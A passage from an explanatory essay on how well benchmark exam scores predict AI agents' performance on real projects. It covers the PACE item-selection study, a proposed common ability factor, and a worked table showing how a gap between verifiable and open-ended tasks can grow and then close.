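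*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents (2026)* compared ten models on tests of reading long documents and on agent tasks, and also found weak correlations, especially with coding and tool use. However, it correlated the absolute sizes of the gaps between pairs of models. This measure leaves out which model is ahead, so it can miss a consistent ranking.

The ranking of leading models also varies by field. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on Epoch AI's software engineering index. A buyer who chose a programming agent by the general index alone would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

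### Choosing questions that predict

The low correlations come from existing exams, which weren't designed to predict agent performance. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) searched for short test items that do predict it. It used nearly 60,000 items from 19 benchmarks, covering knowledge, planning, debugging and tool use, along with results for 14 models on four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

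For each agent benchmark, the researchers picked items on which the models' results followed the same order as their agent scores, and items that captured broad differences between models. They then used a regression to predict a model's agent score from its results on those items. To test the method, they repeatedly left out one model, fitted the regression to the others and predicted the missing model's score. The predictions were within four percentage points on average and put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A set of 100 items predicted well and cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

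This is the best evidence that short questions can predict both rank and level on agent tasks. But with so many items and so few models, some items will match the agent scores by chance, although testing on a left-out model guards against this. That test does not remove the effect of release date, because a newer model is still likely to do better on both kinds of test. The method also needs agent scores from other models, so it can't predict performance on a kind of project that no agent has tried.

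Developers could also undermine such a test by training on its items. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, exam scores could overstate how well these models would do on a project relative to other models released around the same time.

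### One ability or a growing gap?

Epoch AI interprets the correlations between benchmark scores as evidence of "a common factor driving AI capabilities". If so, a model that improves at exams will usually improve at projects too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But it treats this result partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing.

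A common factor can cover only abilities that someone has tested. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that current benchmarks concentrate on what models have already mastered and largely leave out abilities such as remembering past events, continuing to learn, and metacognition (judging one's own thinking). The pipeline analyst used all three when she traced the error to her own work from the first day.

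Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". Their main evidence is CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks. In its first results, leading agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

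These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's correlations concern how systems rank against each other, while the rejected papers concern the absolute quality of the work. In the table of invented systems, the correlation was nearly perfect even though there were five failures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), written by people on opposite sides of the wider debate about AI, says that benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028 but that high scores do not amount to automating real work.

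The gap between scores on two sets of tasks can grow even if a single ability determines both. One example uses Epoch AI's formula with a slope of 0.2 and invented difficulties of 150 for a set of verifiable tasks and 170 for a set of open-ended ones.

| Model's ability | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 0.2% | 12 |
| 150 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
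| 160 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 170 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 180 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 |

The gap grows quickly between 140 and 160 and then closes, although the same ability determines both scores throughout. Researchers who measured models only up to 160 might conclude that progress on verifiable tasks was not carrying over to open-ended ones. To tell a lasting gap from a temporary one, they would have to check whether open-ended results fall further and further below what a model's other scores predict.

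The common factor better explains why the same few models lead most benchmarks, why PACE works, and why the index came close to GPT-6 Astra's time horizon. It also fits Claude Fable 5.2's gains over its predecessor on both Humanity's Last Exam and the human-judged projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Kapoor and colleagues' view better explains why leading models write papers that reviewers reject and produce work that Epoch AI would send back. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. OpenAI's nearly flat internal 80% horizon fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues, but changes in what researchers delegated could also explain it. Newer models did better on METR's evaluation-design task than models from a year earlier, which suggests that judgment is improving too. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

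Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with better models and scaffolds. If they included several models released around the same time in each round, they could also see whether those with higher exam scores wrote better papers.
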